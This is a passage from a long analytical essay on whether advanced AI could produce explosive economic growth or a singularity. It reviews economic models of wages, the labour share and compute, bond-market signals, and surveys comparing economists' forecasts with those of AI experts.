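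Official statistics would add a further delay. The revised productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 September, came out ten weeks later, on 8 December. In the example with doublings, the singularity would be due before that release. By the paper's calculations, a response that takes twelve months to prepare must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready. In the paper's example, the doubling time starts out shorter than that.

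Delays in using new AI systems would make rapid growth in capability easier to see in economic data. Li and colleagues confirm Ord's point that a minimum time for each cycle rules out a finite-time singularity. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability would eventually double about every 6.4 months, so a system 100 times as capable as the original would be 10,000 times as capable about half a year later. Even then, quarterly GDP data would include only two or three observations of that hundredfold increase.

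### What GDP misses

Rapid growth may also have already begun without appearing in the statistics. New products make it difficult to adjust GDP for price changes. A price index can record that a phone became cheaper after it went on sale, but it misses what buyers gained from being able to own one at all. It can also treat an improved product as a more expensive version of the old one.

Nordhaus uses phone cameras as an example. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and took pictures as good as those from a separate camera costing perhaps $100 to $200. He roughly estimates that the extra photographs people took were worth about $25 billion in 2015, most of which GDP would not include.

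Errors of this kind matter less when businesses buy the technology. If better software lets an airline fly more passengers with the same planes, official output rises even if statisticians have misjudged the software. In the 2002 US figures that Nordhaus examined, businesses bought 77 percent of information technology. Consumers' purchases of it were about 2.5 percent of GDP.

He then supposes that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in those consumer products by 10 points a year, which he considers an upper bound. The 2017 version of his paper gives the effect on the whole economy as 0.025 points a year, but 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25. The corrected figure is a quarter of the TFP growth he reports for 2000–2014, which is too large to ignore but far too small to hide a singularity. Statisticians would have to underestimate the growth of these products by about 700 points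 a year to make 20 percent growth look like 2.6 percent.

AI could make the problem worse by replacing things that people used to pay for. Suppose a tenant pays a lawyer $100 for a letter and next year gets an equally good one free from a chatbot. Statisticians would record a fall in price and no loss of output if they treated the two letters as the same product, but a fall in output if they saw only less spending on lawyers. GDP could then understate AI's benefits for years, particularly in law, education and medical advice, where quality is hard to measure. But if an economy were doubling its factories, power stations and housing every few years, the growth would show up in physical quantities even if statisticians measured chatbots poorly.

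### Interest rates as a forecast

Official data come with a delay, but prices in financial markets already reflect what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to test for expectations of transformative AI. They argued that these rates would be high if people expected AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction.

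People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have little reason to save now, and the same is true of people who expect to be dead by then. Both groups would rather spend today, and some would borrow to do it, which pushes interest rates up. A rise in rates therefore cannot show which of the two outcomes people expect.

Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Explosive growth would then make a bond payment in 30 years almost worthless to its owner, and extinction would make it completely worthless. If investors see a 10 percent chance that one or the other will happen well before the bond matures, they will pay about 10 percent less for it, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 25 percent chance adds about 1 point, and a 50 percent chance adds 2.3 points. Bond yields can therefore show that investors are not confident of a singularity,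 but they can hardly show whether investors think one is possible.

The yield on 30-year US inflation-protected bonds rose from about 1.5 percent in January 2023 to about 2.5 percent at the end of 2025. In the example, a new 25 percent chance of explosive growth or extinction would cause a rise of that size. Heavy government borrowing or tighter monetary policy could also cause it, and the yield alone does not identify the cause.

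*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, this means that investors had lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. But prices respond only to surprises, so a strong AI model that investors had expected to be even stronger could lower yields while AI progress remained fast. The sample of releases is also small.

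Yields also may not rise as the theory predicts. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down even if they expect the economy to boom. Uncertainty about the future also pushes rates down. An investor who thinks the market is wrong about the 2040s may have to wait many years to profit from betting against it, so mistaken prices can last.

Nordhaus writes that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This seems to conflict with his own model, in which output per unit of capital rises without limit, so the return on capital should rise too. This disagreement over the direction of the effect is a reason to be cautious about treating any single movement in yields as a forecast.

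Interest rates at least help to interpret the labour share. Cho and Williams (2026), in *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus*, note that the labour share and the natural rate of interest, the rate that keeps the economy in balance, have both fallen significantly over the past 25 years. They argue that structural changes that affect the natural rate also affect the labour share. If savers had expected explosive growth, rates should have risen as the labour share fell, so most of the fall in the labour share since 2000 probably has other causes.

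Share prices are harder to use. Expectations of large AI profits raise them, but the higher interest rates that should accompany explosive growth make distant profits worth less today. AI shares would also boom if investors expected a few companies to take a larger part of an economy growing at 3 percent a year.

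## AGI's economic effects in models without a singularity

AGI could make shareholders richer at workers' expense even if the economy never grew unusually fast. Several economists have modelled wages and ownership in economies where output stays finite. Most expect the labour share to fall, but they disagree about wages, for reasons that have little to do with whether growth explodes.

### When computing power can do any job

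Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AGI as a way to turn computing power (compute) into any kind of useful work. Some work may need so much compute that automating it isn't worthwhile. For example, an AI therapist might make up for lacking a human touch by knowing the patient perfectly and never getting tired, but still cost more than a human therapist. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

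He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing food and energy is probably a bottleneck. Live performance may be supplementary, if people are content with the same number of concerts as they get richer.

AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy. People can still do this work, but an hour of their time is then worth only the compute it saves. Suppose a unit of compute can replace one worker and produces $50,000 of output a year. With 100 workers and 100 units of compute, the economy produces $10 million, half of which goes to workers. If compute grows to 9,900 units, output rises to $500 million. Each worker still earns $50,000, but their share of output falls to 1 percent.

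Wages stay above zero because compute is scarce, and any compute that replaces a worker has to come from another use. The cost of that compute also limits wages. For example, a musician in a supplementary job can't charge more than an AI replacement would cost, however rich the audience becomes.

Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. If AGI needed as much compute as a brain, that capacity could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Trammell and Korinek, who assume 10^15 operations a second for the brain and use newer chip figures, estimate that the chips of early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers. They say this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that continued, it would match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in 7 to 18 years, depending on which estimates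 are right. Another ten doublings, which would take a little over eight years, would then cut the labour share to about 0.1 percent.

### What keeps growth steady

Output in this economy grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does the science, growth is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, because some of the compute goes into improving technology. With β at 3.1, compute growth of 20 percent a year produces output growth of about 26 percent. Compute growth of 23 percent passes the threshold for explosive growth, but there is no singularity in either case because the growth rate stays constant.

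Growth stays steady only because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, as in Moore's law, and does not let a richer economy build chips faster. He notes that a growth explosion would require "an exploding amount of compute". But an economy that reinvested a constant share of its output in chips would get that, through the feedback loop between output and research. The condition that Aghion, Jones and Jones derived implies that an economy in which capital earns nearly all income reaches a finite-time singularity however quickly ideas get harder to find. The labour share falls to zero with or without Restrepo's assumption, because compute outgrows the workforce.

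A shortage of natural resources could also keep growth steady. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all production work and land (their term for any fixed resource) earns 5 percent of income. If total factor productivity grows by a constant 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where capital earns a third of income. That reaches Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, although the growth rate does not rise over time.

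Automating research without automating production has a smaller long-run effect. On a common estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, it raises long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth could still surge first, because the chips available in early 2026 could already have supported enough virtual researchers to roughly double the world's research workforce. Trammell and Korinek point out that such a surge might also bring forward the automation of production, which would have much larger effects.

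### Why wages could rise or fall

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. They could withdraw to a zone without AGI, produce things as they did before, and earn their old wages. An efficient economy would let them leave if they produced less in the AGI economy than in the zone, so their total pay in the AGI economy must be at least as high as before. The argument applies only to total pay. Workers whose last scarce skill becomes automatable take a pay cut, which is sudden if the algorithms for automating that skill arrive when compute is already plentiful.

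The argument also starts from an economy with no compute or other capital. Real workers would have to take tools, vehicles and buildings into the zone, and the owners of that capital might have more profitable uses for it.

Trammell and Korinek show how more efficient robots can reduce wages. In one of their models, investors can put capital either into robots or into equipment for human workers. When robots become more efficient, investors move capital out of equipment until both earn the same return, leaving workers with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, doubling the robots' efficiency cuts wages by 29 percent. In that case, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

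Small changes to the model reverse the result. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Newcomers with the same skills as existing workers leave wages unchanged once the capital stock has adjusted, while newcomers with different skills raise the existing workers' total pay. So if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, an abundance of them can raise wages quickly. Scarce land reduces this effect. In the example with 20 percent growth, wages do not grow if machines and people are perfect substitutes.

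### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much compute they need and assumes that machines take them over in that order. Wages stay above the cost of renting a machine as long as there is plenty of capital for the tasks that machines can do. If automation advances faster than capital accumulates, some people have to work on tasks that machines can also do, and competition lowers all wages to the cost of renting a machine.

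This can happen well before full automation. When their simulation begins, machines can do 61 percent of tasks. If the capital stock stayed the same, wages would collapse once machines could do 82 percent. With their parameters, wages would fall about 64 percent below their starting level, to what a worker in the model could produce without machines. The collapse is consistent with Restrepo's argument, which implies only that workers will earn at least that much.

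Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise with it.
- **AGI within 20 years.** Wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete. Growth settles at 18 percent a year.
- **AGI within five years.** The same happens sooner, with wages collapsing after about three years.
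- **A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks.** Wages collapse, but recover from about the ninth year as investment catches up.

If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth depends on the speed of automation. The table applies the paper's formula to the same parameters.

| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
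| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | Wages collapse and then stagnate |

Up to 9 percent, faster automation helps workers, because each person can concentrate on fewer tasks with more machinery behind them. Beyond that, investment can't keep up. At 15 percent, output still grows by 18 percent a year while wages grow by 6, so the labour share tends to zero. (The paper's statement of this case has the share tending to one, which contradicts its own growth rates.)

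The 18 percent growth that accompanies the collapse is steady and well below the explosive threshold. A singularity might even be better for workers. When Korinek and Suh let AI also automate research, better technology raises both wages and the return on capital, and output can take off. Workers do badly in the version with the least growth, which instead adds a scarce mineral that earns 10 percent of income. In that version, wages peak after about ten years and the economy eventually stops growing, even though machines never take over every task.

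Wages could also hold up if people insist on human priests, judges or performers. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Forecasts for the next decade can leave out AGI. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which making a task cheaper raises the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) in proportion to the task's share of costs. Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect 20 percent of US labour tasks, that using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those, and that it would cut their total cost by 14.4 percent. Multiplying these three figures gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

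He then lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. AI should help less with work such as difficult diagnoses, where success depends on context and is hard to measure. When he includes extra investment, his main estimates of the gain in GDP are around 1 percent.

These numbers mostly reflect the capabilities of early chatbots. The saving comes from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, in which AI cut labour costs by 27 percent on average. The share of profitable tasks comes from a study of computer vision. The 20 percent figure allows for some expected improvement in software, but Acemoglu excludes faster scientific progress because he thinks it is unlikely to matter within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objected that if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15, the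 estimate would be misleading even if literally correct.

AI can now do much longer tasks and, by METR's assessment, is probably speeding up AI research. That makes excluding science harder to defend, though AI research is only a small part of science.

The use of AI has grown too. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that the tasks AI affects make up 14 percent of all work in mid-2026. They assume that people use AI about a tenth of the time they perform these tasks, and that it makes that work 35 to 57 percent more productive. The same kind of multiplication implies that AI has already raised TFP by about 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024, or roughly half of what Acemoglu expected in ten years. This is only a rough check, because the productivity gain is an assumption and part of the calculation relies on usage data from a single assistant,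 Anthropic's Claude.

The method can also produce large effects. If AI affected half of all tasks, people used it 60 percent of the time and it more than doubled their productivity, the formula would give a TFP gain of about 14 percent, over 20 times Acemoglu's figure.

Even the small gains he predicts may not benefit workers. He expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income, and probably to reduce the real earnings of women with little education. If AI created harmful work, such as online manipulation, GDP could also rise while people became worse off. In one very speculative example, measured GDP rises by 2 percent and welfare falls by 0.72 percent.

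### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can happen only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Factories took some 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around them.

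Slow adoption can keep economic gains small for years, even if AI is very capable. In the example with a 14 percent gain (about 13 percent when calculated exactly), using AI for 20 percent of the affected work instead of 60 percent reduces the gain to about 4 percent. The rest of the gain is only postponed, so slow adoption is a stronger reason to expect small gains by 2030 than by 2060.

Evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, but most used AI for only a few tasks. People have taken up chatbots faster than many earlier technologies, however. AGI might shorten the delay in adoption, since it could itself write the software and plan the reorganisation that firms need. It would have less influence over licensing rules, legal liability or a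 hospital's willingness to trust it.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues put these competing expectations into one model for the Anthropic Institute, a research body of the AI company Anthropic. They divide US workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all other occupations, which AI does not directly affect in the model. They build scenarios by choosing how much work AI can do in 2030, how widely people use it, how much it saves and how often it replaces a worker outright, but they do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

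| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
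| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Capital income compared with no AI | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme one, the fast-growth side would probably win its bet with Moll. Yet Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot generate a singularity. New ideas in the model make people more productive but do not automate anything, and the feedback from research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

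The 15 percent growth comes from AI spreading quickly through cognitive work while also getting better at it. This moves output to a higher level, but growth has to slow as AI runs out of cognitive work to take over. If AI did all cognitive work, with the same gain per task as in 2030, the total gain in TFP would go from 13 percent to about 30 percent and then stop. Robots could prolong the growth, but the model leaves them out, which is the main reason the model ends in 2030.

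Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, says its extreme scenario would likely require self-improving AI. The model takes the gains from self-improvement as an input, so the scenario shows what an intelligence explosion could do to the economy over a few years but not whether one will happen. Some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought it might understate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

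### Pay cuts or lost jobs

Unemployment in these scenarios depends on how fast cognitive jobs disappear, how easily people can change occupation and how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment is 21.5 percent lower in 2030 than in mid-2026. If cognitive wages could fall freely, they would end up 42 percent below their level without AI, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages were very rigid, 24 percent would be unemployed, and those who kept their jobs would earn 2.8 percent more than without AI.

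Average wages depend on how readily investors supply capital, much as they do in Korinek and Suh's analysis. In the main version of the extreme scenario, average wages are 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If investors supply new capital only at much higher returns, average wages are 9.2 percent lower than without AI, although GDP is 21 percent higher. If investors supply capital at an unchanged return, wages are 30 percent higher.

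These results are for broad groups and leave out much hardship. In the model, a displaced software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage instead of a trainee's. Some reviewers instead questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all.

### Who owns the machines

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, so almost all the additional GDP goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that fully compensating cognitive workers would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

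Ownership of compute matters far more once the labour share approaches zero. In the earlier example with 9,900 units of compute, each of the 100 workers would receive $4.95 million a year from an equal share of the compute, on top of a $50,000 wage. Someone who owned 1 percent of an equal share would earn about as much from it as from working. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the income from compute or treating compute as a public resource, like land.

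The faster compute grows, the sooner this happens. In that example, the labour share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent in about 25 years if compute grows by 20 percent a year, and in about 230 years if it grows by 2 percent.

| Effect of AGI | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large rise or fall in wages | Neither a singularity nor explosive growth | Wages collapse at 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's model, and slower automation makes them rise |
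| Labour share near zero | Neither | Machines only have to be able to do all essential work and keep growing in number |
| High unemployment | Neither | It reaches 11.9% at 15% growth, and depends on how fast jobs disappear and wages adjust |
| Income that depends mainly on ownership | Neither | It follows from the fall in the labour share |
| Growth of 5 to 20% a year | Neither | Fast adoption is enough for a few years, and full automation of production can sustain it |
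| Growth of 30% a year or more | Explosive growth, by definition | Compute growth of 23% a year is enough in Restrepo's model |
| Growth that accelerates without limit | Explosive growth, but not a finite-time singularity | Steadily improving machines can produce it if no resource runs short |
| Infinite output on a definite date | A finite-time singularity, by definition | Output has to feed back strongly enough into research and machines |

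## Why economists and AI developers forecast different growth

Many economists expect AI to add a fraction of a percentage point to annual growth, while people who build AI tend to expect far more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

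Economists and AI developers might disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what very capable AI would do to an economy. Each new AI model provides evidence about AI's capabilities, but not necessarily about its economic effects.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026. They were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth overall and then under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030.

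In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all five-day jobs, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely firms use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61 percent, almost the same as the AI experts' 62 percent. The table shows each group's median growth forecasts.

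| Group | 2025–2029 overall | 2025–2029 if rapid | 2045–2049 overall | 2045–2049 if rapid | 80% range for 2045–2049 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Forecasts for the later period better show what people think capable AI would do, because even in the rapid scenario the new abilities might not arrive until 2030. For that period, the typical AI expert sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 9.3 percent. Every group's median forecast is far below explosive growth.

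Economists do expect rapid progress to change how many people work and how wealth is distributed. They forecast that labour force participation, the share of adults who have or are looking for a job, will fall from 62.6 percent in early 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. Their pooled forecasts give roughly a one-in-seven chance that it falls below 45 percent. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023.

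Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing to slow adoption, comparing AI to electricity and personal computers. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that outweigh these obstacles.

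Growth forecasts are a poor guide to which policies people want. The public and economists forecast similar growth, but 57 percent of the public support a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists and 35 percent of AI experts. Economists prefer retraining displaced workers, which 72 percent of them support.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and it took eight hours on average. They invited every living Nobel laureate in economics and other prominent figures, but only two of the 69 economists in the sample came from that group. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates.

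### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Karger and colleagues then worked out where the spread in forecasts comes from. They turned each person's answers into a bell curve of possible growth rates. They had asked for a full range of outcomes only for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios.

If we repeatedly pick a scenario at random, using the forecasters' own probabilities, then a forecaster, and then a growth rate from that person's curve, the growth rates vary widely. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, divides into four parts.

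| Source of the spread in growth forecasts for 2045–2049 | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Most of the spread in growth forecasts comes from the uncertainty each forecaster states in their own forecast. Nearly all of the disagreement between forecasters is about how a given level of AI ability would affect growth. Among economists, disagreement about this accounts for more than 50 times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress.

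The method could have produced the opposite result. In an example in the paper, one forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expects it to bring 8 percent growth. Another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of at most a little over 2 percent. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for only 3 percent.

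Economists' disagreement about AI progress has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to raise growth only slightly. The published variances imply that, on average, they expect growth in the late 2040s to be about 1.4 percentage points higher with rapid progress than without it. An economist who raises the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 24 percent should therefore raise their overall growth forecast by only 0.14 points. For the same change in probability, someone who thinks rapid progress would lift growth from 3 to 30 percent should raise their forecast by 2.7 points.

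The result is good evidence about disagreement among economists but weaker evidence about why they disagree with the AI industry forecasters who expect the fastest growth. The analysis capped growth at 10 percent to limit the influence of a few extreme answers, but some AI experts' forecasts were well above that. It also dropped 16 percent of the economists' growth forecasts for 2050 as inconsistent. Economists who think rapid AI progress is likely and would change growth a lot are more likely to fail this consistency check, so dropping the inconsistent forecasts probably makes beliefs about AI progress look less important.

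A second survey supports the main finding. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, included some of the same questions in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the first survey. Yet the median growth forecast was still 2.5 percent for 2025–2029 and only 3 percent for 2045–2049. The two surveys sampled different people, so the comparison is rough.

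### Cunningham's collection of forecasts

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30.

Many of the differences come from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, assumes that it could replace up to a quarter of current work. Korinek and Suh's figure of 18 percent growth comes from a scenario in which AGI arrives within 20 years.

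But economic assumptions matter too. The 30 percent figure comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model, in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. In the weak-link formula from earlier, with an elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited supply of tasks that earn 30 percent of income raises output by about 17 percent in total. The two calculations assume similar amounts of automation but differ in how easily automated tasks can substitute for the remaining ones.

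The collection also contains fewer independent estimates than it seems to. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's method and most of his numbers. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity assumption partly from Goldman Sachs.

The highest figures, 18 and 30 percent, are total growth rates rather than additions to growth, and both come from scenarios. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, but much of that gap depends on treating such a scenario as a forecast.

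### AGI as extra workers

In a later draft, Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, asks what standard models imply if AI can do every task that any person can, including physical work through robots. He starts with 100 million AGIs, each equivalent to one worker, and doubles their number every year. Once they greatly outnumber people, the effective workforce also nearly doubles every year. If labour earns two thirds of income, doubling it raises output by 59 percent, even before firms add any capital. (Cunningham says a third, which is too low for his own assumptions.)

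He argues that slow adoption would not hold growth back for long. If the economy's potential output doubled every year and actual output closed only 3.5 percent of the gap between the two each year, growth would be about 3 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second, 21 percent in the third and 55 percent in the fifth. At that rate of adoption, closing half of a fixed gap would take about 20 years.

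This argument is a good reply to anyone who accepts full automation and relies only on adoption lags. Its weak point is the assumption that the economy keeps closing the same fraction of the gap between actual and potential output, even as that gap grows very large. By the fifth year, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and firms would have to build factories and power stations far faster than they ever have. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

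He finds the economists' forecasts hard to square with the rapid scenario, which he considers close to AGI. The economists expect growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s after rapid progress and 2 percent after slow progress, although AI would by then have had almost 20 more years to improve. Some people have told him that the forecasts are moderate because AGI could also shrink the economy. But the median economist sees a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent with rapid progress, and the same chance of growth below 0.4 percent overall. Economists who feared a collapse should have given a lower number for rapid progress than overall.

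The difference between AI doing "most" tasks and "every" task could partly explain why the forecasts differ. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for 20 years makes output about 35 percent higher. The weak-link formula, again with an elasticity of 0.3, gives the same gain if AI can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that earn half of income. The economists' forecast is therefore reasonable if AI cannot do about half of the economy's work, but that is a cautious reading of a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

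Cunningham is unsure how much of the dispute is about what people mean by AGI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could likewise seem to disagree about economics when they are imagining different abilities under the same scenario. They think the effect is small because respondents' written explanations were broadly consistent. Those who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That difference could matter a great deal for growth, because AI needs robots to do physical work.

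### Changes of mind since the survey

The survey closed before some of the most striking advances of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how they changed his mind. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

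An important reason was that, about a month earlier, an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because companies can test directly whether a new method makes training more efficient, without needing a theory of why it works.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that anyone who expects current models to automate all office work is "totally wrong". Many economists have a similar view of present-day AI. Patel changed his mind about how quickly narrow progress in AI research will lead to AI good at everything else.

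Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself dramatically within three years on a roughly fixed stock of chips. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the chance of this rapid self-improvement above 50 percent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Both agree that the world needs a plan even at Erdil's lower odds.

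Cunningham's description fits their dispute well, because they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Many economists could accept Kokotajlo's dates for AI research and still forecast modest growth. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects its abilities to keep growing very rapidly, yet he predicts that it will add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

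Economists have become more vocal about the urgency of preparing for AI. Axios reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and other economists organised a statement in July titled "We Must Act Now", which initially had more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Cunningham lists one signatory, Tyler Cowen, among people who think AGI would not upend the world, so someone can want governments to prepare and still expect ordinary growth.

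### How much the date of AGI matters

A framework centred on the date of AGI is most useful to people who already agree about AGI's effects. If AGI arrived in 2030 instead of 2040, output in 2050 would be about 15 percent higher if AGI adds 1.4 points to annual growth, but about ten times as high if it raises growth from 3 percent to 30 percent. Kokotajlo and Erdil therefore have good reason to argue about dates, while an economist who expects the smaller effect would learn more from studying adoption and weak links.

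Forecasters could make their disagreements clearer by giving a probability that AI will have particular abilities by a certain date, and then forecasting economic growth for the years after it gains them. They would need to say whether those abilities include physical work, and whether AI can do most tasks or all of them.

The economists' forecasts of AI use offer one way to test their explanation. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3 percent of US work hours in 2024, and the economists expect it to assist 10 percent in 2030, or 24 percent if progress is rapid. If slow adoption is the main constraint on growth, growth should pick up as that share rises. If AI assists a quarter of work hours and growth is still about 2.5 percent, weak links would be a more likely explanation than slow adoption, even if AGI had arrived when the optimists predicted.

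## Using singularity scenarios in policy and planning

Governments have to set tax rates, pension rules and energy plans before economists agree on what AGI would do to growth. They usually plan around a baseline in which output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages grow with it. Even officials who think a singularity is very unlikely can learn from replacing that baseline with an extreme scenario.

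Officials can use extreme scenarios to test assumptions that nobody notices while the baseline holds. If wages and output rise together in every forecast, a finance ministry has no reason to ask what would happen to its revenue if wages stopped rising with output. The answer matters even without a singularity, since the US labour share is already the lowest on record. Some of the weaknesses that officials find will also cost little to fix, so fixing them can be worthwhile even if the risk is small.

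### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

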